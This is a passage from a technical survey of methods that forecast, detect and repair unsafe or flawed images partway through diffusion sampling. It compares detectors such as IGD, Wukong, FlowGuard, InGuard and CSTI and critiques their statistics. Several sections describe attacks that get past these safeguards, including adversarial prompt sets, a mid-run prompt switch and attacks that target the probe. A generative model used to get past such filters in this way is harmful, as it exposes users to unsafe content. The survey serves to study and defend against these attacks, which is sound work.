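Attention probably carries useful information, since the detector in the first row stopped 62.35% of failures and only 6.18% of successes, and a detector without such information would stop both equally often. Some of the difference may come from the name alone, if certain objects go missing more often than others. Once the network has the name and the predicted image, adding attention raises both rates by only about two percentage points. Removing the predicted image causes a drop of 14.6 points, so at this stage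 HEaD+ works mostly by checking an unfinished picture for a named object.

That balance might be different at earlier steps, when the image is still blurry. The ablation covers only step 25, by which time the main objects are usually visible.

### Stopping at step 5 or step 25

Checking earlier avoids more of the steps in each failed run but makes more mistakes. At step 5, the full network stopped 50.16% of failures and allowed 90.22% of successes to continue. At step 25, these rates were 76.95% and 93.40%. Betti and colleagues estimate that checking at step 5 reduces the time needed to get an image with all the requested objects by 37.73%, compared with 14.18% at step 25.

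Those savings come from a simulation whose assumptions inflate them. The paper defines the stopping rate for whole runs, but the simulation code applies it separately to each object. For a prompt with four objects, a failed run therefore has four chances of being stopped, even if three of the objects are present. At step 5, this raises a 50% stopping rate to about 94%. With Stable Diffusion 2's completion rate of 30.61%, this per-object rule gives savings of about 37.5% and 14.1%, very close to the published figures.

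If instead one object is missing and the network classifies each object with its reported accuracy, a check at step 5 would stop about 63% of failed runs, and the saving would shrink to about 9%. The saving with a check at step 25 would be about 6%. The earlier check would still save more, but by a much smaller margin.

Mistakes on good runs also add up. If each present object has a 90.22% chance of passing at step 5, all four pass in only about 66% of complete pictures, so HEaD+ discards about a third of the runs that would have succeeded. This only wastes time when the system can try again, but a safety filter with the same error rate would refuse legitimate requests.

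The results for finished images don't depend on the simulation. When prompted for five objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew at least four of them in 11.68% of images. HEaD+, with up to five restarts, raised that share to 19.53%. *Attend-and-Excite*, which changes the latent instead of the seed, reached 28.01%. HEaD+ also raised the share for PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, from 42.80% to 51.65% without retraining.

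An added module predicts where each object's centre will be and checks simple relations such as "left of". Among Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures containing both requested objects, the relation was correct in 48.5% without HEaD+, 33.2% with HEaD+ alone and 55.2% with HEaD+ and the module. The module does not cover actions, which often distinguish a violent scene from a harmless one.

### Diffusion Probe

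*Diffusion Probe* uses attention maps but no predicted image. A small convolutional network takes the early attention maps for the prompt's words, along with the step number, and predicts the score that ImageReward, a model trained to imitate human preferences, will give the finished image. For FLUX.1, the maps come from ten consecutive blocks in the middle of the model. The researchers trained the probe on images from 15,000 COCO captions and tested it on another 5,000.

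They measured the probe's accuracy with rank correlation and AUC. Rank correlation measures how well the predicted order of the images matches the true order, with 1 for a perfect match. To compute the AUC, they split the images at the median score. The AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random image from the better half above one from the worse half, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | AUC at step 1 of 25 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Rank correlation at step 5 |
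|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The first-step maps predict quality poorly, although they are enough to detect many memorised prompts. The forecast is good by step 5 and improves little by step 10. Cross-attention was also a better input than self-attention, with a rank correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.61.

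Choosing among seeds is a harder test than ranking images from different prompts, because every candidate has the same words. The probe reduced the time for choosing among ten seeds from 147 to 43 seconds. But on FLUX.1 it barely improved the average ImageReward, from 1.02 with random seeds to 1.06. On SDXL the average rose from 0.71 to 0.82. A likely reason for the small gain on FLUX.1 is that much of the probe's accuracy comes from recognising difficult prompts, whose images score poorly with most seeds. If so, a classifier that uses only the text embeddings could match part of the probe's performance before sampling begins. Testing such a classifier on the same images would show how much the attention maps add.

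### Why unsafe content is a different problem

Copying changes the model's attention because the model has overfitted to a few embeddings, but a model can produce a nude or violent picture without overfitting. It may have learned the subject from thousands of varied images and may spread its attention over the prompt as it does for a landscape. In that case, neither entropy nor the head scores would indicate that the picture is unsafe.

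HEaD+ forecasts missing objects using the attention map of a word in the prompt, but an innocuous prompt that leads to nudity contains no word for it. An operator could still give the detector the name "nudity" and the predicted image. This combination of name and predicted image was the stronger one in the ablation, but it makes the detector an image classifier working on an unfinished picture.

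*Diffusion Probe* predicts how much people will like an image and how well it matches the prompt. An explicit image that accurately follows an explicit prompt could score highly on both. The network could be retrained on safety labels, but its current accuracy doesn't show how well that would work, especially because a median split labels half of all images "bad", while unsafe images are usually much rarer.

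Restarting with another seed may not work for unsafe images either. It helps HEaD+ because another seed often produces the missing object, but a prompt that asks for sexual content may produce it with almost every seed. None of these forecasting methods has been tested on prompts written to evade it.

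## Forecasting unsafe images before they are finished

Researchers have also built early detectors specifically for unsafe images, most of which don't use attention maps. Some analyze the prompt's embeddings before sampling starts, and others analyze the model's internal signals partway through sampling.

### Text embeddings, before sampling

*Latent Guard* (2024) describes a prompt filter that detects concepts instead of particular words. It uses a small network added to the image model's text encoder and trained on prompts generated by a language model. The training is contrastive, which means it pulls the embeddings of matching items together and pushes the rest apart. The filter checks whether a new prompt's embeddings contain any blacklisted concept, and the operator can add or remove concepts without retraining.

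GuardT2I, also from 2024, tries to expose prompts written to evade filters. It feeds the embeddings to a language model that turns them back into ordinary text. If a string of odd words has nearly the same embeddings as a description of a nude figure, the recovered text should reveal the nudity.

Both filters did poorly in later tests, though the developers of rival methods ran those tests. *Seeing It Before It Happens* measured how often each filter flagged harmless prompts when set to catch 95% of unsafe ones. Latent Guard flagged 82% of harmless prompts and GuardT2I flagged 36%. GuardT2I did better against unsafe prompts rewritten by attack software, which it was designed to catch. Its false-alarm rate was 15% in tests with those prompts and 57% in tests with ordinary I2P prompts.

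Text embeddings may be more useful in newer image models, which use large language models as encoders. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages a prompt's token embeddings and passes the result to a small network, which grades the prompt for pornography, gore and five copyrighted characters. In tests with five image models and 10,000 prompts, the network gave the right pornography grade for 93.0–93.8% of prompts, compared with 90.7% for a separate text classifier at least 18 times its size. It raised false alarms on 3.8–6.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.0% for the classifier. The training and test prompts came from the same process, so the network may do worse on real requests.

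None of these filters takes the seed into account, so a detector can't distinguish a safe image from an unsafe one with the same prompt until the denoiser is running.

### Predicted noise, at step 5

In-Generation Detection (IGD), the method in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, feeds the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50 into a five-layer network. The network outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and image generation stops if the output is "unsafe".

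The researchers chose predicted noise as the signal because it seems to depend less on wording than text embeddings do. They rewrote sexual prompts from I2P using an attack called Ring-A-Bell. When they plotted the text embeddings, the original and rewritten prompts formed separate groups, but the predicted noise for the two sets overlapped heavily. A classifier trained only on the original prompts could therefore recognise the rewritten ones.

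IGD's network was trained on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 COCO captions, with no attack prompts. Its accuracy was 90.96% on new I2P prompts and captions, and 93.94% on a set that included prompts from five attack methods. Half the prompts in each test set were harmless. To catch 95% of the ordinary unsafe prompts, IGD had to flag 26% of the harmless ones, so the reported average accuracy of 92.45% overstates how usable it is.

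It is also unclear what the network learned. The study labelled every I2P prompt "unsafe", although Schramowski and colleagues found that most images from these prompts were harmless. I2P prompts are written in a different style from COCO captions, so the network may partly be detecting this difference.

The results at other steps add to this doubt. Accuracy fell from 91.0% at step 5 to 80.8% at step 15, then rose to 90.3% at step 50. A detector that recognised the image as it formed should improve as the image becomes clearer. The dip has no published explanation, but it would make sense if the early signal mostly reflected the prompt.

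### U-Net features, read with the model's own attention weights

Wukong, the detector in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, looks for chosen concepts whether or not the prompt mentions them. It works in four stages:

1. The denoiser runs for a few steps and stops just before its last cross-attention layer.
2. The text encoder encodes one word for each of I2P's seven categories, such as "sexual" and "violence". "Wound" stands for self-harm, to keep it to a single word.
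3. The detector multiplies these embeddings by the layer's key matrix and the image features by its query matrix. Their products are the scores that the layer would compute if those embeddings came from the prompt.
4. A softmax over image positions turns the scores into weights. A newly trained value matrix and classifier then produce a score for each category.

Wukong spreads each concept's attention across the image positions, whereas the original layer spreads each image position's attention across the tokens. Unlike the ordinary attention maps, this gives the detector a map for "sexual" even when the prompt is innocuous. Because the detector is a trained classifier, the maps don't have to be faithful.

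One argument for checking early comes from an experiment in which Stable Diffusion ran its first step with the prompt "A girl is covered with blood in the bathroom" and all the remaining steps with "A dog is on the grass". The finished picture still contained blood.

In the Wukong dataset, vision-language models label each combination of prompt and seed by the image it produced. This is a better test of forecasting than IGD's, because the detector can't score perfectly by recognising unsafe prompts alone. The Wukong paper reports that its detector performs much better than text filters and has accuracy comparable to that of image filters.

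### Rough pictures and clean-latent estimates

Another approach is to make the unfinished picture clear enough for an image classifier. The usual decoder is slow, so Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, replace it with a linear formula:

x̂ = Wz + b

Here z is the current latent, and W and b are numbers fitted to match the output of the real decoder. Fitting them on as few as 100 pairs of latents and images is enough to produce recognisable pictures of 128 × 128 pixels. FlowGuard then removes fine detail, where much of the noise lies, and passes the picture to a classifier. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier first on late, fairly clean steps and then on progressively noisier ones, down to step 20 of 50. In their tests, the linear formula cut decoding time from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds.

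Each image model needs its own W and b, but they all share one classifier. Yang and colleagues trained it on five models and tested it on those five and four others. People labelled the finished test images. At step 20, the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe images caught with the share of flagged images that are unsafe, was 0.86–0.90 on the five training models and 0.74–0.88 on the other four. This is good evidence that a detector can transfer between models, but FlowGuard's errors on some models are serious. It missed about a third of unsafe images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the published figures imply false-positive rates from about 8% to 28%, depending on the model.

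FlowGuard decodes the noisy latent itself. InGuard instead uses the model's estimate of the finished latent, which for a rectified-flow model is

ẑ₀ = z_t − t · v

where v is the velocity the denoiser has just predicted. At an early step the estimate can show a recognisable scene while the latent still looks like noise. Computing it takes one subtraction and no extra pass through the denoiser. An image classifier adapted to read latents then checks the estimate for pornography, gore and the five characters.

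Wang and colleagues tested this check on models that use only 9, 10 or 20 denoising steps. They placed it after step 4, 5 or 9 respectively, so stopping a run there avoids 50–56% of the steps. The check's average F1 score was only 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points below that of an image classifier run on finished pictures. They call steps 4, 5 and 9 the "deployed" steps, but these are settings in an experiment on open models, not evidence of use in a live service.

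In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) use a clean-latent estimate to decide when to steer a run away from unsafe content. They decode the estimate and score it with NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. Because this is slow, they train a small probe to predict the same score directly from the latent. The probe's AUC of 0.96 measures how well it matches the slower check at the same step, not how well an early score predicts whether the finished image will be unsafe.

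Very early checks may be unreliable. In their measurements on three versions of Stable Diffusion, the CLIP similarity between the decoded estimate and the final image exceeded 0.90 only when about 15 of the 50 steps were left. But CLIP similarity compares whole images, so a classifier might still recognise nudity much sooner.

Han and Lee also tested an attack that starts with a safe prompt, then switches to an unsafe one partway through and slightly alters the latent. When the switch came after 35 of the 50 steps, the attack still made 65% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images unsafe. The attacker needs control of the sampling process, which an ordinary user of an online service wouldn't have. Early steps can determine some unsafe content, as in the bloody bathroom example, but a run that looks safe early on can still become unsafe.

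An attacker who knows about the probe can also weaken it. The probe missed 4% of unsafe cases on normal runs and 17% when the attack targeted the probe and the steering together.

### CSTI: the difference the prompt makes

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), a method that bases a warning signal on the difference between the runs with and without the prompt in classifier-free guidance.

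The method records the activations of one block in the middle of the network at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. At each of these steps it computes

D_t = H_t(prompt) − H_t(no prompt)

where H_t is the set of activations at step t. These activations are divided into channels, each of which has a value at every image position. CSTI reduces each channel of D_t to two numbers, the mean and the root mean square (the square root of the average squared value).

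The mean and the root mean square measure different things. If a channel's differences at four positions are 0.4, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.4, the mean is 0 and the root mean square is 0.4. If all four are 0.1, both are 0.1. The mean alone would miss the first pattern, although the prompt's effect there is four times as large. In tests, the average detection rate was 85.9% with only the mean, 82.6% with only the root mean square, and 94.5% with both.

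CSTI joins the numbers from the three steps into one list, compresses it to 128 values and passes them to logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. If the classifier's score is too high, the run stops after step 15.

Li and colleagues trained a separate detector for each combination of image model and concept (nudity or violence). Each detector learned from 144 examples of its concept and 256 harmless examples. None of the examples came from attacks. The five image models were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Z-Image, so the test covered both U-Nets and transformers.

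They then tested CSTI on six collections of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts, including several written to defeat safety measures. They compared it with six other detectors, setting each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 300 harmless prompts. The table gives the detection rates for five of the six, with nudity and violence weighted equally.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Z-Image |
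|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 40.3% | 40.3% | 42.0% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| GuardT2I | 40.0% | 39.9% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 40.3% |
| IGD | 90.8% | 87.1% | 83.8% | 75.9% | 79.8% |
| Wukong | 84.2% | 86.9% | 80.0% | 77.6% | 76.2% |
| Detect-and-Guide (detection only) | 49.3% | 54.0% | 42.7% | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| CSTI | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 95.8% |

The sixth competing method, an ordinary text classifier, detected 25%. CSTI had the highest detection rate in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and prompt collection. Its lowest rate was 78.4%, for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on attack prompts from the MMA-Diffusion collection.

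Li and colleagues ran all the rival detectors themselves and adapted some to new image models. The gap between CSTI and IGD is about four points on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but more than 16 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. IGD's developers had tested it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, so part of the larger gap may be due to poor adaptation. The comparison doesn't include FlowGuard or InGuard.

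### The attention-map detector

Detect-and-Guide relies more directly on attention maps than any other method in the table. It uses the cross-attention maps of specially optimised tokens to find harmful regions, then repairs those regions. Li and colleagues used only the detection part, which caught 43–60% of unsafe prompts on average.

It performed worst on violence. Averaging the separate results gives detection rates of 55–84% for nudity, depending on the image model, and 27–50% for violence. Its developers built it to detect nudity, so the nudity scores are a fairer test, but they are still well below CSTI's.

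The detector did better at not flagging harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones. Li and colleagues tested it on 1,600 prompts from OVERT-mini, a benchmark of such prompts.

| Detector | False-positive rate, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | False-positive rate, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| CSTI | 5.27% | 8.25% |
| Detect-and-Guide (detection only) | 7.78% | 8.11% |
| IGD | 15.78% | 16.24% |
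| Latent Guard | 16.38% | 14.20% |
| Wukong | 20.38% | 18.21% |
| GuardT2I | 32.50% | 26.13% |

Detect-and-Guide and CSTI raised the fewest false alarms. The trainable detectors had first adapted to 200 other OVERT prompts, an advantage they might not have in practice. The results also don't include how many unsafe prompts each detector caught at the same settings, and a detector that rarely raises an alarm will have few false alarms even if it misses many unsafe prompts.

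These results don't rule out attention as a safety signal, because Detect-and-Guide is only one way to read attention maps. Wukong caught far more unsafe prompts by combining attention weights with a trained classifier.

### Unsafe prompts and unsafe pictures

CSTI's results measure how well it recognises unsafe prompts, not how well it forecasts unsafe images. Li and colleagues label a prompt "unsafe" even if the image model fails to produce the unsafe content, because they want to stop risky requests whether or not an attack succeeds. The test therefore can't show whether CSTI distinguishes between two seeds when, from the same prompt, one gives a clothed figure and the other a nude one.

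The test also lacks a comparison with a linear classifier trained on the text embeddings of CSTI's 144 concept examples and 256 harmless ones. Latent Guard and GuardT2I are not substitutes for this comparison, because they use their own training data and handle text differently. If the linear classifier did nearly as well as CSTI, running the denoiser would add little. This is a real possibility, given the strong results for InGuard's prompt classifier.

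Wukong and FlowGuard take their labels from finished images, so their results are more direct evidence about forecasting. The most informative test would use only prompts that give safe images with some seeds and unsafe images with others. Telling a prompt's safe seeds from its unsafe ones better than chance would then require the image model's own signals.

### How early CSTI can decide

At a 5% false-positive rate, CSTI detected 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts using step 5 alone. It detected 92.2% of prompts overall using step 15 alone, and 94.5% using the three steps together. Waiting until step 15 instead of step 5 raises detection by several percentage points but uses another fifth of the denoising steps.

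Li and colleagues chose the threshold behind these rates using the same 300 harmless prompts on which they measured the 5% false-positive rate. An operator could not set a threshold this way. Only 15 of the prompts caused false alarms, so the true false-positive rate at that threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

They also tested a more realistic procedure, setting the threshold on 200 separate harmless prompts. A request counts as unsafe if no more than 14 of the 200 score at least as high as it does. If future harmless requests resemble those 200, this rule should keep the average false-positive rate at or below 7.5%.

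| Steps used | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 5 only | 15.9% |
| 10 only | 13.5% |
| 15 only | 10.4% |
| 5, 10 and 15 together | 4.2% |

All three single-step detectors had false-alarm rates above the 7.5% limit, and the rate at step 5 was more than twice the limit. Rates that far above the limit suggest that the new harmless prompts differed from the earlier 200 in ways that affect these detectors. An operator who relied on step 5 to save time would have refused about one harmless request in six. Combining the steps seems to help more with false alarms than with missed prompts.

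### How many alarms are right

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1% are unsafe. With CSTI's average detection rate of 94.5% and a 5% false-positive rate, the outcome is:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,000 | 945 |
| Harmless | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,895 |

Only 945 of the 5,895 alarms, about 16%, are correct. To make half of them correct at the same detection rate, the service would need a false-positive rate of about 0.95%, roughly a fifth of the rate in the tests. If 10% of requests were unsafe, about 68% of the alarms would be correct even at the tested false-positive rate.

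A second check could reduce wrongful refusals. If it removed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the correct ones, about 64% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But if the check only works on finished images, flagged runs would have to continue to the end, which loses the time saved by stopping early.

Those savings are also small when few requests are unsafe. In Li and colleagues' tests, stopping after step 15 cut the time for an intercepted image by 61–72%. In the example, however, the detector stops unsafe requests that make up less than 1% of the total. Saving 70% of the time on each reduces the service's total generation time by about 0.7%. Stopping the 4,950 harmless requests would save about five times as much, but those users would not get their pictures. Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to intercept early in a service with few unsafe requests. Early detection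 is more useful if it catches images that other filters miss or gives a repair method time to act.

### Early warning with only four steps

Many newer image models generate a picture in one to four steps. Developers usually make these models by distillation, training a "student" model to reproduce in a few large steps what a slower "teacher" does in many small ones. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, found that this speed can make images less safe. They gave 1,000 sexual prompts to two teacher-student pairs and checked the images with NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's own safety checker.

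| Model | Steps | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by the safety checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (teacher) | 28 | 24.3% | 54.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo (student) | 4 | 32.3% | 66.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev (teacher) | 50 | 25.6% | 61.1% |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 4 | 32.8% | 70.7% |

NudeNet flagged about 30% more images from the students than from their teachers. FLUX Schnell, another few-step model, was slightly safer than FLUX.1-dev on the NudeNet measure, at 23.5%. Schnell's makers have not disclosed its teacher, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

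Using fewer steps in the same model had a smaller effect. When Ziv and Sharif cut FLUX.1-dev from 50 steps to 16, NudeNet's rate rose from 25.6% to 28.1%. Cutting Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 28 steps to 16 raised it only from 24.3% to 24.9%. Most of the difference between students and teachers may therefore come from the distillation or from the much larger cut to four steps.

Few-step models also leave little time for a warning. The next table shows where each detector's main check would fall in a four-step run, based on the share of steps completed.

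| Detector | Main check | Same point in a four-step run |
|---|---|---|
| IGD | Step 5 of 50 | 0.4 steps |
| CSTI | Step 15 of 50 | 1.2 steps |
| FlowGuard | Step 20 of 50 | 1.6 steps |
| InGuard | Step 4 of 9 to step 5 of 10 | 1.8 to 2 steps |

A check can use the denoiser's output only after a complete step, so in a four-step run it can skip at most three steps. In a one-step model, denoising is finished before the check can run, so it can skip only the decoding. Text encoding, decoding and the check itself also take up a larger share of the time in a short run.

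CSTI is also harder to apply to models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. According to Ziv and Sharif, these models learn the effect of guidance during distillation and then run without a separate pass for the empty prompt. CSTI uses that pass to compute its difference. An operator could add it back for the check, but this would add roughly one denoising pass to a run that has only four.

Detectors that use a clean-latent estimate may suit few-step models better. A few-step model has to make large changes at each step, so its first estimate may already resemble a finished picture. InGuard's results on runs of 9 and 10 steps are encouraging, but they don't cover runs of four steps or fewer. With so few steps, a fast check of the finished latent before decoding might lose little time compared with an early warning, and it could use the whole image.

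## Repairing an image while it is being generated

An operator who detects unsafe content partway through a run can change the remaining steps instead of stopping. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary edit instead of a refused request. But beyond detecting the unsafe content, the operator must remove it and still produce a coherent picture that matches the harmless part of the prompt.

### Guidance away from an unsafe prompt

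Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues published together with I2P, repairs images without using attention maps. It adds a third noise prediction, εs, to classifier-free guidance. This prediction uses a fixed text listing 20 unwanted things, including violence, nudity and weapons. At each step the sampler computes

ε̂ = ε∅ + s[εp − ε∅ − μ(εs − ε∅)]

The result moves towards the prompt and away from the unwanted text. The method sets μ separately for each entry of the latent. If εp − εs is at or above a threshold λ, μ is 0 and nothing changes. Otherwise μ is the size of that difference multiplied by a safety scale, up to a limit of 1. (The printed formula has a minimum of 1 instead, but the explanation beside it describes a limit.)

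In the earlier guidance example, ε∅ = 0.2, εp = 0.3 and s = 7.5 gave 0.95. With εs = 0.35, λ = 0.01 and a safety scale of 1,000, the difference εp − εs is −0.05, so μ reaches its limit of 1. The result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.15) = −0.175, so guidance now lowers the entry from 0.2 instead of raising it. If εs were 0.22, the difference would be 0.08, which is above λ, and the entry would stay at 0.95.

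Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings. The weakest waits 15 steps before acting, so that the composition can form, and the strongest acts from the first step. On I2P, the share of images classed as inappropriate fell from 39% to 29% with the weakest setting, and to 19%, 13% and 9% with the progressively stronger ones. The second-weakest setting, called medium, tended to put nude figures in something like a bikini, and the two strongest in something closer to a dress.

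The method is much weaker against prompts written to defeat it. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) tested it on three sets of adversarial nudity prompts and then added a controller that adjusts the guidance at every step. The controller compares the direction that would suppress nudity with the direction that preserves the rest of the prompt, then suppresses strongly, suppresses cautiously or leaves the original method unchanged.

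| Attack success rate, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion with the controller | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% |

The controller works mainly from the three noise predictions that Safe Latent Diffusion already computes. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score was 31.4 without protection, 29.3 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 28.7 with the controller, so the controller's extra safety reduced prompt matching only slightly further. A repair based on attention maps has to outperform the controller to justify using the maps, but most of the comparisons below are only with Safe Latent Diffusion.

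### Detect-and-Guide

In *Detect-and-Guide*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use attention to decide where guidance acts and how strongly. They first computed an attention map for "nude person" from Stable Diffusion 1.4's queries and keys, whether or not the prompt contained those words. The map spread into the background and highlighted a cat. They attribute the highlighted cat to the broad meaning of "nude", which can also describe an unclothed animal.

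They then trained the embedding of these tokens and left the model's weights unchanged:

1. A language model wrote prompts, and an image model generated pictures from them. The team selected five unsafe and three safe pictures in various styles, some of them with dogs and cats.
2. A segmentation tool outlined the nude regions and left out parts such as hair and faces. The safe pictures received empty outlines.
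3. The team saved the U-Net's features at all 50 steps and adjusted the embedding until its maps matched the outlines. They used the layers at 16 × 16 and 32 × 32, because the 64 × 64 maps were too noisy.

From the empty outlines, the token learns when to mark nothing, which DAAM's maps cannot do. After training, values above 0.5 in the token's map mostly indicated nudity on a human figure, and a prompt for "a nude wall" produced few of them. The map from a single step was enough, so the method can use it immediately.

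The guidance formula is the same as before, except that S × M replaces μ. M is 1 where the map is at least 0.01 and a selection rule from SEGA, an earlier guidance method for image editing, also picks the entry. S is five times the fraction of the image that the unsafe region covers, multiplied by a factor that rises from 1 to 5 with the value on the map. For a region covering 10% of the image, S is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 where the map is brightest. Guidance starts after five steps, but the method applies none if values of 0.01 or more cover at least 80% of the image, because such a broad map usually means no object has formed yet.

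Li and colleagues generated four images for each of 931 sexual prompts from I2P and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet found. They repeated the count on two sets of adversarial prompts. The erase rate is the reduction in that count compared with the unprotected model. The last column gives the VQA score for ordinary captions, which is a vision-language model's rating of how well images match their prompts.

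| Method | Body parts, I2P | Erase rate, Ring-A-Bell | Erase rate, MMA-Diffusion | VQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,070 | – | – | 0.70 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 207 | 43.15% | 48.43% | 0.64 |
| SEGA | 155 | 66.54% | 65.41% | 0.70 |
| Detect-and-Guide | 86 | 88.14% | 77.60% | 0.72 |

Detect-and-Guide removed the most nudity of the four methods, and its images matched ordinary captions as well as the unprotected model's did. Some methods that change the model's weights removed more, but the one that removed the most lowered the VQA score to 0.42. In the published row for MMA-Diffusion, the total (127) and the count for buttocks (612) appear to be swapped, because the categories add up only if the total is 612, which also matches the erase rate of 77.60%.

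Within these totals, detections fell much more for female figures than for male ones. On I2P, detections of exposed female chests fell from 838 to 47 (94%), while those of male chests fell from 91 to 32 (65%). On Ring-A-Bell, the reductions were 92% and 38%. The token may have been learned mainly from female figures, since five unsafe pictures can't cover much variety. Many operators would allow a bare male chest anyway, but detections of male genitalia on I2P rose from four to five.

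Li and colleagues also describe nudity that the method cannot remove. Some prompts trigger a memorised unsafe image, and the run settles on it in fewer than five steps, before guidance begins. Guidance then has little effect because no safe picture lies near the memorised one. Li and colleagues leave this problem to future work, but Ren and colleagues' attention-entropy test could in principle flag some of these prompts in time because it uses the first step. For blood and weapons, Li and colleagues show that the method can work with about three labelled images per concept, but their only evidence is example pictures.

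### Changing the attention itself

Detect-and-Guide reads attention and then changes the noise prediction, while other methods change the attention itself. An early attempt, *Attention Shift* (Garg and Tiwari, 2024), used a language model to rewrite unsafe prompts, for example turning "machine gun" into "machine toy", and then used Prompt-to-Prompt re-weighting to strengthen "toy" tenfold. The results were mixed in a test with 100 images per category, and the test didn't separate the effects of the re-weighting and the new prompt.

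Introspective Attention Modulation, by Azam and colleagues, looks for unsafe patterns in the model's attention and corrects them at every step. They tested it on FLUX.1-dev with a LoRA (a small set of added weights) trained to make the model produce explicit images. This is a hard case because such a LoRA can undo safety training.

Before generation, the method trains a logistic regression for each attention head on images labelled safe or unsafe. Each regression learns a table of coefficients, W, the same shape as the head's attention map, and a penalty drives most of the coefficients to zero. The head's unsafe score is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the map and W. As the formula is written, each coefficient has a fixed position, so it applies to whichever word is at that position in the prompt.

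During generation, the method looks for new attention weights φ that minimise

L(φ) = Σ‖φ − Φsafe‖² + λ Σ⟨φ, W⟩ + (1/η) Σ KL(φ‖Φ)

Each sum runs over all heads. The first term keeps the weights close to a safe reference, Φsafe, which Azam and colleagues describe as available from the base model. The second lowers the unsafe score. The third measures the difference between two distributions and keeps φ close to the model's current attention, Φ. In practice, the method starts from Φ and takes five small gradient steps instead of computing the third term, so φ cannot move far. The model then repeats the denoising pass with φ in place of its own attention.

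After each gradient step, the method applies softmax to make the weights sum to one. As described, this would make the weights more equal even with no safety correction. The weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 from the example with "dog", "ball" and "grass" would become about 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The working code probably applies the correction to the scores instead, since the finished images keep their quality.

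The table gives the main results on I2P and on SneakyPrompts, a set of prompts designed to get past filters.

| Measure | I2P, before | I2P, after | SneakyPrompts, before | SneakyPrompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity rate, NudeNet | 56.3% | 39.6% | 81.5% | 70.5% |
| Unsafe rate, vision-language model | 8.1% | 1.7% | 60.0% | 48.0% |

CLIP scores rose slightly on both sets. The method did better than the five other methods tested, most of which erase concepts from the weights, but NudeNet still detected nudity in seven in ten images from the harder prompts.

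Azam and colleagues summarise the strength of a repair with an "introspection ratio":

α = 1 − ‖φ − Φsafe‖ / ‖Φ − Φsafe‖

The ratio is 1 when the new weights equal the safe reference and 0 when they equal the original attention, so a higher ratio should mean a stronger repair. In the results, however, 0.5 is labelled "light" and 0.25 is labelled "strong". The description of the experiments also pairs the largest safety weight, λ = 1.5, with 0.5, the "light" ratio. Nudity rates on I2P fall steadily from 53.3% at the light setting to 39.6% at the strong one, but anyone reproducing the work would have to find out which number produces which setting.

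It is also unclear how much the regressions contribute. If Φsafe comes from FLUX without the add-on, the first term alone would undo part of the add-on's effect. The main experiments vary only the overall strength, so they don't separate the first term's effect from that of the regressions. The method would suit a service that runs add-ons uploaded by its users. It offers little protection when people run the model themselves, because anyone who can install the add-on can also remove the repair.

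### Repairs confined to a region

SafeCtrl, described by Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCtrl*, trains both a detector and the repair that follows it. The detector uses learned "unsafe" tokens and new projection matrices to read the features of Stable Diffusion 2.1. It needs about ten outlined images per concept and produces a map M̄ with values from 0 to 1. The repair consists of a second set of key and value matrices for the prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained these on pairs of safe and unsafe images, so that the model would favour the safe one. At each cross-attention layer the two outputs are blended:

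Z_new = (1 − M̄) × Z + M̄ × Z′

Z is the layer's usual output and Z′ is the output from the safer matrices. Where the map is 0, the layer's output is unchanged. On I2P, NudeNet detections fell from 586 to 55, while the CLIP score barely changed (31.65 to 31.54).

Zhang and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy on cars, horses and faces because they had no large set of outlined unsafe images. Its maps became accurate only late in the run, so SafeCtrl makes most of its changes then.

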